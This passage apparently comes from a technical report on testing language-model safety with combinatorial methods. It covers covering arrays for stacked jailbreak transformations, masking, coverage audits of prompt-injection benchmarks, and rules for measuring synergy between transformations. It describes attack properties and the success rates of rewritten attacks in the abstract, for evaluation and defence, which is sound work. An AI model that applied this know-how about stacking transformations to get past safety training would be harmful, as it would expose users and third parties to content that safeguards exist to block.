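| 5% | 5% | 59 |

Highly reliable jailbreaks seem to be a small minority. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models, and only 151 (4.7 percent) succeeded at least nine times in ten on every model.

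One remedy is the kind of array described earlier, in which every combination appears several times. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) gives the example of five appearances, which make an undetected fault much less likely than a single appearance does. But a pair that succeeds 10 percent of the time still has a 0.59 probability of being missed in all five.

The number of tests needed to make each combination appear more often depends on the factors. For FAR.AI's 21 on/off augmentations, repeating the eight-test pairwise array 29 times would take 232 tests. An orthogonal array can make each combination appear 29 times in 116 tests, because each pair of augmentations has four on/off combinations and 4 × 29 = 116. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* proves that, for a fixed strength and number of levels, the minimum number of tests grows in proportion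 to log k + λ, where k is the number of factors and λ is the required number of appearances, so requiring more appearances adds to the tests needed for more factors rather than multiplying them.

There is no such saving for core strategies and re-encodings. Each test contains only one of their 414 pairings, so 29 appearances of each take 414 × 29 = 12,006 tests. The 414-test design from the previous section, which switches each augmentation on with a probability of 30 percent, therefore gives very uneven protection:

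| Type of pair | Appearances in 414 tests | Chance of detecting a pair that succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy and re-encoding | 1 | 10% |
| Core strategy and follow-up | 2 or 3 | 19% or 27% |
| Core strategy and augmentation | about 5 | 42% |
| Re-encoding and augmentation | about 7 | 50% |
| Two augmentations | about 37 | 98% |

All five types count as fully covered. The percentages also assume that nothing else in the stack affects the pair, which is often untrue.

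### Masking

*Masking* occurs when something in a test prevents other combinations in the same test from having their usual effect. *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, by Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues, gives the example of a program's help option. The program prints its help menu and exits, so the other settings go untested. In a prompt, an encoding that the model can't read or a framing that makes it refuse immediately could have the same effect.

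The five-test array from the previous section shows how this defeats pairwise coverage. Tests 4 and 5 both apply transformations A and B, but test 4 also applies D, and test 5 also applies C. Suppose A and B together produce a harmful answer unless C or D is present. Then neither test produces one, and the array misses the failure even though it covers the pair A and B twice. The trigger is a combination of four factors, "A on, B on, C off, D off", which only the full set of 16 tests is guaranteed to include.

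A pair that works only when m other transformations are absent has a trigger of m + 2 factors, so a low-order failure can become a high-order one when other transformations block it. Applying fewer transformations per test reduces the problem. If five transformations block a pair and the tester switches each on with a probability of 50 percent, all five are off in only 3 percent of tests. Lowering the probability to 30 percent raises that share to 17 percent.

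Dumlu (2011), in *Feedback Driven Adaptive Combinatorial Testing*, measured masking in the database system MySQL by running 738 of MySQL's own test cases on a pairwise array of 20 configurations covering 23 options. Of all the valid combinations of a pair of settings and a test case, 55 percent were never actually tested, because MySQL didn't compile in some configurations and test cases that needed different settings were skipped in others. One outdated setting alone stopped 11 of the 20 configurations from compiling. This also hid a second fault, because most of the configurations with that fault were among those 11.

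Dumlu addressed masking by testing in rounds. After each round, an algorithm looked for settings associated with the failures, and the next array avoided them while retesting the combinations they had masked. After three rounds and 34 configurations, the number of masked combinations had fallen by 54 percent. Seven more rounds brought the reduction to 66 percent but raised the total to 182 configurations. The running time grew from about four and a half hours for the first round to 49 hours for all ten. The number of distinct errors found rose by 23 percent. Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues tested this approach on two large open-source systems in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing* (2014) and likewise concluded that masking occurs in practice.

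Masking is harder to notice in a language model than in MySQL, which reports when a test case skips itself. A model may give the same refusal whether the pair is ineffective or another transformation has blocked it. The persistence check used by Bugnot and colleagues can show whether a transformation survives into the final prompt, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly.

A tester can check for that by sending a harmless question through the same stack. If the model can't answer it, the stack has probably garbled the request, and if the model refuses, the framing itself may be causing refusals. This takes one extra prompt per stack, or more if the answers vary. One extra prompt doubles the number of prompts if each stack gets only one harmful request but adds little if it gets fifty.

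The tester can also put each pair in several different stacks. Suppose that half of the possible stacks containing a pair block it, and that in the other half it succeeds 10 percent of the time. Running one randomly chosen stack 29 times has a 48 percent chance of finding the pair. More repeats can't raise this above 50 percent, because half of the stacks block the pair. Running 29 different stacks once each raises the chance to 77 percent, and running 59 raises it to 95 percent. For the same number of prompts, trying different stacks is better at finding failures than repeating one, but the tester still needs to repeat a particular stack to measure how reliable it is.

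Some combinations are blocked for only one target model. For example, a smaller model may be unable to read an encoding that a larger model reads easily. Software testers face a similar problem when a configuration can run some test cases but not others. They use *test case-aware covering arrays*, which schedule each test case only in configurations where it can run. In an example from Yilmaz and colleagues with three test cases, this raises the number of configurations from 9 to 13 but the number of runs only from 27 to 28. An evaluator could likewise test the encoding only on the models that can read it, instead of excluding it for all of them.

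### Different requests

A software test usually specifies everything that affects the result, but whether a stack works may also depend on the harmful request it is applied to. Testing a pair on only one request can therefore miss a failure, much as testing it in only one stack can. Suppose a pair works half the time on one request in five and never on the others, so its average success rate is 10 percent. Testing it 29 times on one random request has at most a 20 percent chance of finding the failure, while testing it once on each of 29 different random requests has a 95 percent chance.

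Testing every pairing of core strategy and re-encoding on each of FAR.AI's 360 requests would take 414 × 360 = 149,040 prompts per model. The request is then another factor in the covering array, and a pair that works only on certain requests has a three-factor trigger.

Looking only for pairings that work on most requests takes far fewer prompts. A universal jailbreak has a success rate of at least 75 percent, so there is at least a 98 percent chance that it would succeed on one or more of three random requests from the domain. If a pairing were this effective regardless of what else was in the stack, the tester could expect to detect it with three requests per pairing, or 1,242 prompts in total. A single success would only make the pairing a candidate, since weaker pairings would also succeed sometimes.

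A pair's success on one model is also limited evidence that it will work on another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, about 75 percent of reliable jailbreaks carried over between models with the same base model, compared with about 60 percent between models with different base models. The tester therefore has to run the array again for each target model.

### The order of transformations

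Yilmaz and colleagues note that ordinary covering arrays assume order has no effect, which is false for software that responds to sequences of events. It is also false for some prompt transformations, since Bugnot and colleagues found that whether a pair worked could depend on its order. If a tester always applies A before B, but the pair works only with B first, the array will list the pair as covered even though the order that works was never tested.

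Running every test forwards and backwards covers both orders of each pair but doubles the number of tests, and other transformations may still come between the two. Some sequence covering arrays allow such gaps, while others require the transformations to be consecutive. A tester who expects one transformation to act directly on another's output needs the consecutive kind.

### Finding the responsible pair

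As the five-test array showed, a covering array often can't show which combination made a test succeed. A *locating array* avoids this by ensuring that different possible causes, up to a stated number, appear in different sets of tests. A *detecting array* is stricter. Every combination that isn't responsible for a success must appear in at least one test that contains none of the responsible ones. If responsible combinations always work, that test rules out the other combination.

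These arrays require more tests. Yilmaz and colleagues report that an array of strength t + d is enough to find up to d responsible combinations of t factors each, if every factor has a "safe" level that is never part of a responsible combination. Without safe levels, the strength rises to t(d + 1). For an on/off transformation, "off" will usually be safe. But every stack needs a core strategy, and each available strategy might be part of a responsible pair. With FAR.AI's building blocks, locating up to two responsible pairs would take at least 5,796 tests (23 × 18 × 7 × 2) at strength 4 if safe levels exist, and at least 23,184 at strength 6 if they don't.

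Software testers usually locate the cause of a failure by elimination. NIST describes a procedure that lists the combinations in failing tests and removes any that also appear in passing ones. Random answers undermine this method. If a pair of transformations causes a failure 10 percent of the time and appears in five tests, one of which has failed, the chance that the other four also fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The procedure would almost certainly eliminate the true cause. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes locating arrays with built-in redundancy, but for a failure rate this low, comparing averages is still the better method.

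A tester can also investigate only the stacks that succeeded, by removing one transformation at a time and running each shortened stack repeatedly. If a stack of eight transformations succeeds 10 percent of the time, running each of the eight shortened versions 29 times takes 232 prompts. If a version never succeeds, the removed transformation was probably necessary. When there are only a few successes to explain, this takes far fewer prompts than a large locating array.

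### What carries over from software

The coverage guarantee and the problem of masking both apply to prompts, but the NIST percentages don't. None of the six systems was a language model, and part of the likely explanation for the pattern applies only to conventional code. Programs contain explicit conditions, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and most are short. In 7,685 such conditions from aircraft software, NIST found that 74 percent involved one variable and 98 percent involved three or fewer. A language model's refusals come from training rather than written conditions, so there is no similar reason to expect most jailbreaks to need only one or two transformations.

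*TestifAI* treats the idea that most failures are low-order as an assumption, and it remains one for language models. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, already includes a higher-strength, four-way combinatorial method among its baselines, but this doesn't show that strength 4 is enough. A tester can get some evidence about the strength needed with an *incremental covering array*, which starts at low strength and adds tests to reach the next strength. If the three-way tests reveal many failures that the pairwise tests missed, pairs were not enough for that model. The comparison is fair only if both stages test each combination enough times, since additional tests will find more failures by chance alone.

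A version of NIST's table for prompts would also need a different definition of a trigger. In most of the software records, a condition was either necessary for the failure or irrelevant to it. But removing a transformation from a stack might only lower the stack's success rate, say from 40 to 25 percent. The tester would have to decide how large a drop makes a transformation part of the trigger.

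## Measuring which combinations a safety test set contains

Most safety test sets were compiled from published attacks, competition entries and experts' lists, rather than designed as covering arrays. A set's *combinatorial coverage* is the share of all possible t-factor combinations that appear in at least one of its tests. Anyone with the list of tests can calculate it without running the model.

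### Counting the combinations

Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, work through an example with four tests of four on/off factors. In terms of prompts, the factors could again be a persona (A), a fictional setting (B), a translation (C) and an encoding (D):

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
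| 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on | on |

For each pair of factors, the tester checks which of the four possible combinations appear. The cells below list the tests that contain each combination.

| Pair | off, off | off, on | on, off | on, on | Combinations present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2, 4 | 3 | none | 3 of 4 |
| A and C | 1 | 2, 4 | 3 | none | 3 of 4 |
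| A and D | 1, 2 | 4 | none | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| B and C | 1, 3 | none | none | 2, 4 | 2 of 4 |
| B and D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| C and D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 4 |

The four tests contain 19 of the 24 pairwise combinations, so pairwise coverage is 79 percent. Kuhn and colleagues also define a stricter measure, the share of factor pairs for which every combination is present. Only two of the six pairs qualify, which gives 33 percent. Readers therefore need to know which measure a tester means by "pairwise coverage". By the first measure, three-way coverage is 15 of 32 combinations, or 47 percent.

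The count also shows which tests to add. One test with A and B on and the other two off covers three of the five missing combinations. A second test with A and C on and B off covers the remaining two. Adding both brings the total to six tests, one more than a covering array built from scratch would need.

For someone studying stacks, the "on, on" column matters most, but the overall percentage can be high even when a test set covers none of those combinations. Suppose a test set contains the plain request and each transformation on its own, which software testers call a base-choice design. This set contains no stacks. Yet Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for on/off factors, such a design has 75 percent pairwise coverage however many factors there are. With FAR.AI's 21 augmentations, 22 such tests would score 75 percent and leave all 210 pairs of augmentations untried. An evaluator of stacks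 should therefore separately report the share of "on, on" combinations covered.

### A spacecraft test suite with 82 variables

Researchers developed these measures to examine tests of spacecraft software. Engineers wrote 7,489 tests for a system with 82 variables, 75 of which had two possible values. They aimed to check normal operation and a range of faults, not to include particular combinations. According to Kuhn, the tests contained every combination of values for 82 percent of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98 percent of pairs.

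NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the share of individual combinations for this suite and for others that engineers had also designed by conventional methods:

| Test suite | 2-way | 3-way | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |

Six suites for data-analytics software scored much lower, between 12 and 65 percent for pairs.

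The spacecraft's variables have 14,761 pairs of values if no rule excludes any, so the 6 percent gap means nearly 900 pairs went untested. A covering array could include every pair in a few dozen tests, and would need at least 36 because two of the variables have six values each. The 7,489 tests missed some pairs because the engineers chose the tests for other reasons, and many repeated the same combinations.

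*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats the share of combinations left untested as a sign of the remaining risk. It contrasts the spacecraft suite with open-source tests of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, which contained less than half of the pairs and almost no three-way combinations. Inferring risk from coverage is reasonable for conventional software, where a passed test is good evidence that the program handles the combinations in it. A single refusal from a language model is much weaker evidence, because of randomness and masking. A combination missing from the test set is more informative, since it shows that the combination was never tested.

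### How the choice of factors changes the figure

The tester's choice of factors and levels can change the coverage figure more than running extra tests does. Suppose a tester runs each of FAR.AI's 23 core strategies twice, once in plain text and once with the same re-encoding. If the two factors are the core strategy and whether the prompt is re-encoded, the 46 tests cover all 46 pairings. If plain text and each re-encoding are separate levels, there are 414 pairings, and the same tests cover 11 percent.

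Validity rules have a similar effect, because Kuhn and colleagues exclude from the total any combination that the tester has declared invalid. For example, a test set might have 18 tests, one without any re-encoding and one for each of the 17 re-encodings. If the re-encodings are separate switches, these tests have the usual base-choice coverage of 75 percent. If the tester then forbids stacks with two re-encodings, every missing combination becomes invalid, and coverage rises to 100 percent with no new tests.

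Overall coverage can also be high when coverage of one type of pair is much lower. Treating FAR.AI's core strategy, re-encoding and follow-up as three factors and the 21 augmentations as switches gives 3,557 pairwise combinations. If each draw chooses the setting of every factor and switch independently, with equal probability for each option, 1,000 draws will miss about 37 combinations on average, for a coverage of 99 percent. But nearly all of the missed combinations pair a core strategy with a re-encoding, and coverage of those pairs is only 91 percent. Reporting coverage separately for each type of pair would show this difference.

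### From building test sets to auditing them

Garn, Kampel and Leithner were the first to apply combinatorial testing to language models, and they used it to build new tests. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), they took yes/no questions from an existing benchmark and replaced words with synonyms, treating each word as a factor and its synonyms as the levels. They then used a pairwise array to choose which rewritten sentences to send to two early models, T5 and LLaMA. Their aim was to show that the method could work on language models.

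Two years later, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, studied the order of answer options in multiple-choice questions. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo each question with the options in their original order and in six orders from a sequence covering array, and flagged the question if any of the six answers differed from the answer for the original order. On the four subjects where they also ran all 24 orders, they flagged 78 to 100 percent as many questions with the six orders as with all 24.

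The comparison did not include six random orders, so it does not show that the array's orders were better than random ones. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same order, so randomness alone may explain some of the flags. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that future arrays may need to include each combination more than once.

An audit starts instead with tests that already exist. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, carried one out on nine benchmarks for *prompt injection*. In this kind of attack, someone places instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, in the hope that the agent will follow them. The audit describes each attack by nine properties with two categories each:

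| Property | More common or simpler category | Rarer category |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | untrusted | trusted |
| Number of pieces | one | several that work together |
| Visibility to the user | visible | hidden |
| Readability for a person | direct | needs decoding or translation |
| Condition for activation | none | acts only if a condition holds |
| Lasting change to the agent | no | yes, for example in its memory |
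| Relation to the user's task | off-topic | on-topic |
| Intended effect | changes the agent's actions | changes only content |
| User's original task | disrupted | still completed |

These nine properties, each with two categories, give 2⁹ = 512 possible configurations. The 36 pairs of properties have four combinations each, for a total of 144 pairwise combinations. Together, the nine benchmarks left 19 of these (13 percent) untested. Of the 36 combinations that pair two rarer categories, 15 (42 percent) were missing, compared with only four of the other 108.

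Most of the benchmarks focus on attacks that are visible, in one piece and directly readable, with no activation condition or lasting effect. The rarer properties appear mainly in benchmarks built to study one of them, such as StepJack for attacks in several pieces and Trojan Hippo for conditional attacks on an agent's memory. The collection can therefore include two properties but no attack that has both. Having more samples does not solve this, as LLMail-Inject, one of the nine benchmarks, contains 208,095 unique attack samples but only four attack scenarios.

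The 13 percent figure is for all nine benchmarks together, so a developer who runs only one will usually leave many more combinations untested. Some of the gaps may also come from missing information. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and IPIArena, do not state whether the agent should trust the source of an instruction, so Chang and colleagues marked that property as unknown.

Labelling is another source of uncertainty. Chang and colleagues compared automated labels with human ones on 1,049 cases. The cheapest model labelled them all for less than a dollar, but the models had trouble classifying attacks as on-topic or off-topic, which depends on how broadly the topic is defined. The labelling rules treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although both belong to travel. A broader definition would move some attacks from off-topic to on-topic and could change which combinations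 count as untested.

### Cases made to order

Once an audit has found a gap, a tester can try to generate cases that fill it. Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 office-assistant tasks in AgentDojo with a randomly chosen attack, then asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at changing content. Their automated labeller accepted 35 of the 40 rewritten cases on the first attempt and the other five within three.

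None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, but 7 of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5 percent) did when no defence was added. The success rate also rose from 5 to 25 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0 to 45 percent for GPT-4o mini. With only 40 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for Luna's rate runs from about 9 to 32 percent. Attacks succeeded more often with one of the defences, MELON, than with no defence, but the difference was a single case.

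The result shows that a model can do perfectly on a benchmark and still fail on attacks with other properties, but it doesn't establish that the combination of the three properties caused the failures. The generator could also change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the criterion for success, so some of the new attacks may have had easier goals. Chang and colleagues therefore call the differences descriptive rather than causal. They also picked Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so its attack success rate could only stay the same or go up.

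The researchers chose properties they could add within AgentDojo's existing environment, so they did not try to fill the hardest gaps. Attacks that alter an agent's memory or arrive in several pieces usually require changes to the environment itself.

### Attack properties and transformations

The audit's method also works for stacked transformations, but its percentages do not carry over because some of the nine properties are not transformations. A transformation, such as encoding an injected instruction or hiding it from the user's view, leaves the underlying request unchanged. Changing an attack's goal from sending a file to misreporting an invoice total creates a different request. Other properties depend on the system under attack. For example, the agent's policy determines whether an email's source is trusted.

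Even where the two overlap, the categories are much broader than a tester of transformations would want. "Needs decoding or translation" covers every cipher and every language the reader doesn't know, so one encoded example can represent them all. Chang and colleagues treat this property separately in their chart of pairs because anyone can easily encode an existing attack. But a safety evaluator can't count an encoded version as tested just because it would be easy to make.

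A comparable audit of jailbreak test sets would require labeling each prompt with the transformations it contains, in enough detail to distinguish, say, one family of encodings from another. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks could serve as a starting list. Prompts from a generator can be labeled automatically with the transformations it applied, but someone has to label handwritten prompts and decide, for example, where a fictional setting ends and a persona begins.

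### Coverage measured inside the model

A different approach measures what the prompts activate in the model, regardless of how the tester built them. It comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. For neural networks, the simplest equivalent is *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a threshold.

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 13 such measures and found only five practical for language models. Several of the others require a pass over all the training data. Adding 500 paraphrases to 1,500 ordinary questions raised neuron coverage in the attention layers of four models by 3 percent on average, while adding 500 attack prompts raised it by 15 percent. This suggested that neuron coverage could help distinguish new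 kinds of test from repeats.

However, neuron coverage also rises for new prompts that have nothing to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to correct this by measuring only the activity related to harmful content. Their method first runs 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, through the model and records its internal activations in four middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept. The activation of concept j by a prompt x is

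fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's internal activation for the prompt, μ is the average over the calibration set and vⱼ is the direction. A concept counts as active when this value exceeds a threshold. *Pairwise concept coverage* is the number of concept pairs that at least one prompt activates together, divided by the number of possible pairs. With 64 concepts there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, so a prompt that activates 24 concepts covers 276 of them, or 14 percent, by itself.

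To validate the measure, Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts and added different kinds of prompt. A good measure should rise only a little when paraphrases or harmless prompts are added, and most when successful jailbreaks are added. The table gives the average change for three open models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, on two benchmarks of harmful prompts. The last two columns average the five practical neuron measures.

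| Prompts added | Pairwise concepts, SorryBench | Pairwise concepts, ORBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +6.0% | +7.3% | +8.8% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +0.7% | +5.3% | +7.8% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.4% | +1.3% | +21.6% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +6.9% | +11.1% | +9.6% | +12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless prompts, so they are a poor guide to the quality of a safety test set. Pairwise concept coverage did not have this problem, but it was less useful for separating jailbreaks from ordinary harmful prompts. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised the score barely more than ordinary harmful prompts did.

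The absolute score means little by itself. For Qwen, the starting set already scored 1.00 on both benchmarks, so adding prompts could not raise it. For Vicuna on SorryBench, the starting score fell from 0.77 to 0.15 as the threshold rose from 1.5 to 4. In these threshold tests, successful jailbreaks raised the pairwise score less than ordinary harmful prompts did, at every threshold and on both benchmarks. This contradicts the paper's statement that the measure behaves as expected throughout. In a case study on ORBench, the prompt that added the most concept pairs was a benign question about how to protect user data from hackers.

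RACC's concepts are also mostly topics. When Wei and colleagues looked at five of the strongest directions, they found deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. A high pairwise score therefore indicates that the prompts mix many kinds of harm, and a test set could get one without stacking any transformations. Combining a persona with a translation might add no new concept pairs if the topic stays the same. To measure internal coverage of transformations, a developer would have to calibrate the method on transformed prompts and validate it again.

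Outside evaluators can't use the method on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, because it needs access to internal activations. Wei and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The concepts come from each model's activations, so the same test set can get different scores on two models even though it covers the same transformations.

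## Defining additivity, synergy and interference

Coverage describes which combinations a test set contains, but not how they affect the model. Suppose a plain harmful request succeeds 5 percent of the time. With transformation A it succeeds 20 percent of the time, with transformation B 30 percent, and with both 44 percent. Whether A and B help each other depends on how that 44 percent compares with the rate expected if neither affected how the other works, which can be calculated in several sensible ways.

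An *interaction* is the gap between a stack's measured success rate and the rate that a stated no-interaction rule predicts. The gap is *synergy* if the stack does better than the rule predicts and *interference* if it does worse. Pharmacologists have long argued about which rule to use for drug combinations. According to *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015), researchers at a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed as a compromise that, because no single rule is best, anyone who reports synergy should name the rule they used.

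### Four rules, four verdicts

In the formulas below, p₀ is the success rate of the plain request, pA and pB are the rates with transformation A or B alone, and o is the odds, p/(1 − p).

| No-interaction rule | Predicted rate for the stack | In the example | Verdict on 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding percentage points | pA + pB − p₀ | 45% | nearly additive |
| Adding log-odds | o/(1 + o), where o = oA × oB / o₀ | 67% | interference |
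| Independent chances | 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB)/(1 − p₀) | 41% | slight synergy |
| Better single transformation | the larger of pA and pB | 30% | clear synergy |

The simplest definition of additivity adds percentage points. If the baseline rate is 5 percent, and transformation A raises it by 15 points and B by 25, then applying both should give a rate of 5 + 15 + 25 = 45 percent.

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The plain request has odds of 1 to 19. A multiplies them by 4.75 and B by about 8.1, so the stack has odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 percent.

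Pharmacologists call the rule of independent chances *Bliss independence*. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* illustrates it with an organism exposed to two poisons that may attack different vital systems. The organism survives only if it survives both. Similarly, a stack fails only if neither transformation gets the request through. A lowers the failure rate from 95 to 80 percent, which multiplies it by 0.84, and B multiplies it by 0.74. Under this rule, the stack's failure rate should be 95 × 0.84 × 0.74, or about 59 percent, so about 41 percent of requests succeed.

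The last rule asks only whether the stack beats its better part. Bugnot and colleagues use it when they call a pair synergistic.

Testers should write out the formula as well as name the rule, because researchers use the name "Bliss" for different formulas. Tang and colleagues leave out the baseline and use pA + pB − pA × pB, which predicts exactly 44 percent here, so there would be no interaction. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* measures each effect relative to an untreated control, which gives the 41 percent in the table. A study of two plant extracts, *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, calls its score "Bliss" but adds the two effects and subtracts the control, which gives 45 percent.

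Walter and Belo (2023) point out in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. They also define a multiplicative scale, on which the success rates themselves multiply. In the example, this scale predicts a success rate of 20 × 30 / 5 = 120 percent, which is impossible.

Some results get the same label under all four rules. If both transformations help on their own, the independent-chances prediction is never below the better single rate, and the other two predictions are never below the independent-chances prediction. In the example, a stack that succeeded more than 67 percent of the time would be synergistic under all four rules, and one below 30 percent would show interference under all four. Tang and colleagues similarly propose reserving "strong synergy" for drug combinations that exceed the predictions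 of both Bliss independence and *Loewe additivity*, a rule under which a drug combined with itself shows no interaction. Loewe additivity requires knowing how the effect changes with the dose, and most transformations have no dose.

### Choosing a rule

Adding percentage points suits a tester who wants to know how many more harmful answers the stack produces than expected from the separate effects. In the example, 1,000 requests would give 440 harmful answers instead of the predicted 450. Epidemiologists use this scale for a similar reason. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* cites the argument that additive interactions are more meaningful than multiplicative ones for preventing disease. However, the rule can predict success rates above 100 percent. If A alone succeeds 60 percent of the time and B alone 70, it predicts 125 percent,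 so any stack of the two will appear to show interference.

Log-odds avoid this, since their predictions always stay between 0 and 100 percent, and they suit statistical models that estimate the effects of many transformations at once. But they are very sensitive to the success rate of the plain request, which is close to zero for well-defended models. If the plain rate in the example were 1 percent instead of 5, the log-odds prediction would rise from 67 to 91 percent. The prediction from adding percentage points would rise only from 45 to 49 percent, and the one from independent chances from 41 to 43. When no plain request succeeds, as with Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's baseline tests, the log-odds of the measured rate are undefined.

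Independent chances is the natural rule if the tester thinks A and B get past different safeguards. The tester can also use the version without a baseline to check whether an attacker gains anything by stacking A and B instead of sending them as two separate prompts. If the two outcomes are independent, at least one of the separate prompts succeeds 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 percent of the time, the same as the stack. In practice some requests are easier than others, so the outcomes are rarely independent, and the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. A tester who has tried A and B on the same requests can count the requests on which at least one of them succeeded.

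Differences between requests also distort the independent-chances rule. Suppose plain requests never succeed, and half of the requests still fail under every transformation. On the other half, A succeeds 40 percent of the time, B 60 percent and the stack 76 percent, as the rule predicts. Averaged over all requests, these rates are 20, 30 and 38 percent. The rule predicts 44 percent from the averages, so the tester would report 6 points of interference that doesn't exist for any request. Adding percentage points doesn't have this problem, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

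Log-odds do have this problem. One remedy is a model that gives each prompt its own baseline, as in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025). The prompts in that study varied widely in difficulty. A prompt one standard deviation easier than average had almost seven times the odds of success.

Comparing the stack with its more effective transformation alone suits a developer who wants to know whether testing transformations one at a time would understate the risk. This is a lenient test for synergy, because the stack will pass it if the second transformation has any independent chance of success. Tang and colleagues note that researchers tend to favour rules with low predictions, which make synergy easier to find.

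Whichever rule the tester picks, an interaction is weak evidence about what happens inside the model. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism. Synergy also doesn't measure how dangerous a stack is. If the plain request and each part alone succeed 1 percent of the time, a stack that succeeds 6 percent of the time is synergistic under every rule. A stack that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the same as A alone, shows no synergy but could still be a universal jailbreak.

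### Two-by-two and three-factor designs

To measure an interaction, the tester needs success rates for all four combinations of A and B. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design and each combination a *cell*:

| | Without B | With B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5% | 30% | +25 |
| With A | 20% | 44% | +24 |
| Effect of A | +15 | +14 | **−1** |

The *main effect* of A is the average of its effects with and without B, here 14.5 points. FAR.AI's marginal lift is a main effect of this kind. The *interaction contrast* is the difference between A's two effects:

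pAB − pA − pB + p₀ = 44 − 20 − 30 + 5 = −1 point

This equals the gap under the rule of adding percentage points. Some statisticians divide it by two, following Frank Yates, who helped develop factorial experiments in the 1930s. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, explain that halving gives the interaction the same precision as the main effects. The tester has to say which version a figure uses, because dividing by two halves both the interaction and its standard error.

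A main effect can be misleading when the interaction is large. Walwyn and colleagues give the example of a trial with 1,310 smokers and two kinds of text message. The quit rate was 41 percent among smokers who got neither kind, 43 percent with either kind alone and 31 percent with both. Each kind has a main effect of −5 points, although each helped slightly on its own. The interaction is 31 − 43 − 43 + 41 = −14 points. Similarly, a transformation can have a negative marginal lift and still work well in short stacks.

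With a third transformation, C, there are eight cells. Suppose they have these success rates:

| Transformations | Success rate | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | |
| A | 20% | |
| B | 30% | |
| C | 10% | |
| A and B | 44% | −1 |
| A and C | 40% | +15 |
| B and C | 35% | 0 |
| A, B and C | 64% | three-way: 0 |

The *three-way interaction* is the interaction of A and B when C is present minus their interaction when C is absent:

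pABC − pAB − pAC − pBC + pA + pB + pC − p₀

Adding the three separate effects to the plain rate predicts 50 percent for the full stack, 14 points below the measured 64 percent. The pairwise interactions account for the whole difference, almost all of it from the pair A and C, so the three-way interaction is zero. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) defines the three-way interaction differently, as the entire gap between the measured rate and the additive prediction, which would be 14 points here. A nonzero value under that definition shows that tests of single transformations are not enough to predict the stack, but it doesn't show whether tests of pairs would be enough.

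When order matters, the number of pairs doubles, because "A then B" and "B then A" each need a cell. All four rules predict the same rate for both orders, because their formulas are symmetric in A and B. If A then B succeeds 44 percent of the time and B then A only 20 percent, the interactions are −1 and −25 points, and averaging them would hide the difference. Both orders can share the cells for the plain request, A alone and B alone, so a full test of 12 transformations has 145 cells with order and 79 without.

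### How many requests an interaction takes

In 1935, the statistician Jerzy Neyman called interactions between two factors "practically undetectable" in factorial experiments. As Walwyn and colleagues recount, Yates replied that no other kind of experiment could measure them, and that researchers should identify them over a series of experiments. Neyman's concern applies to prompts as well, because an interaction combines the random errors of four measured rates. If each cell has its own n independent requests, with one try each, the standard error of the interaction is

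√{[p₀(1 − p₀) + pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) + pAB(1 − pAB)] / n}

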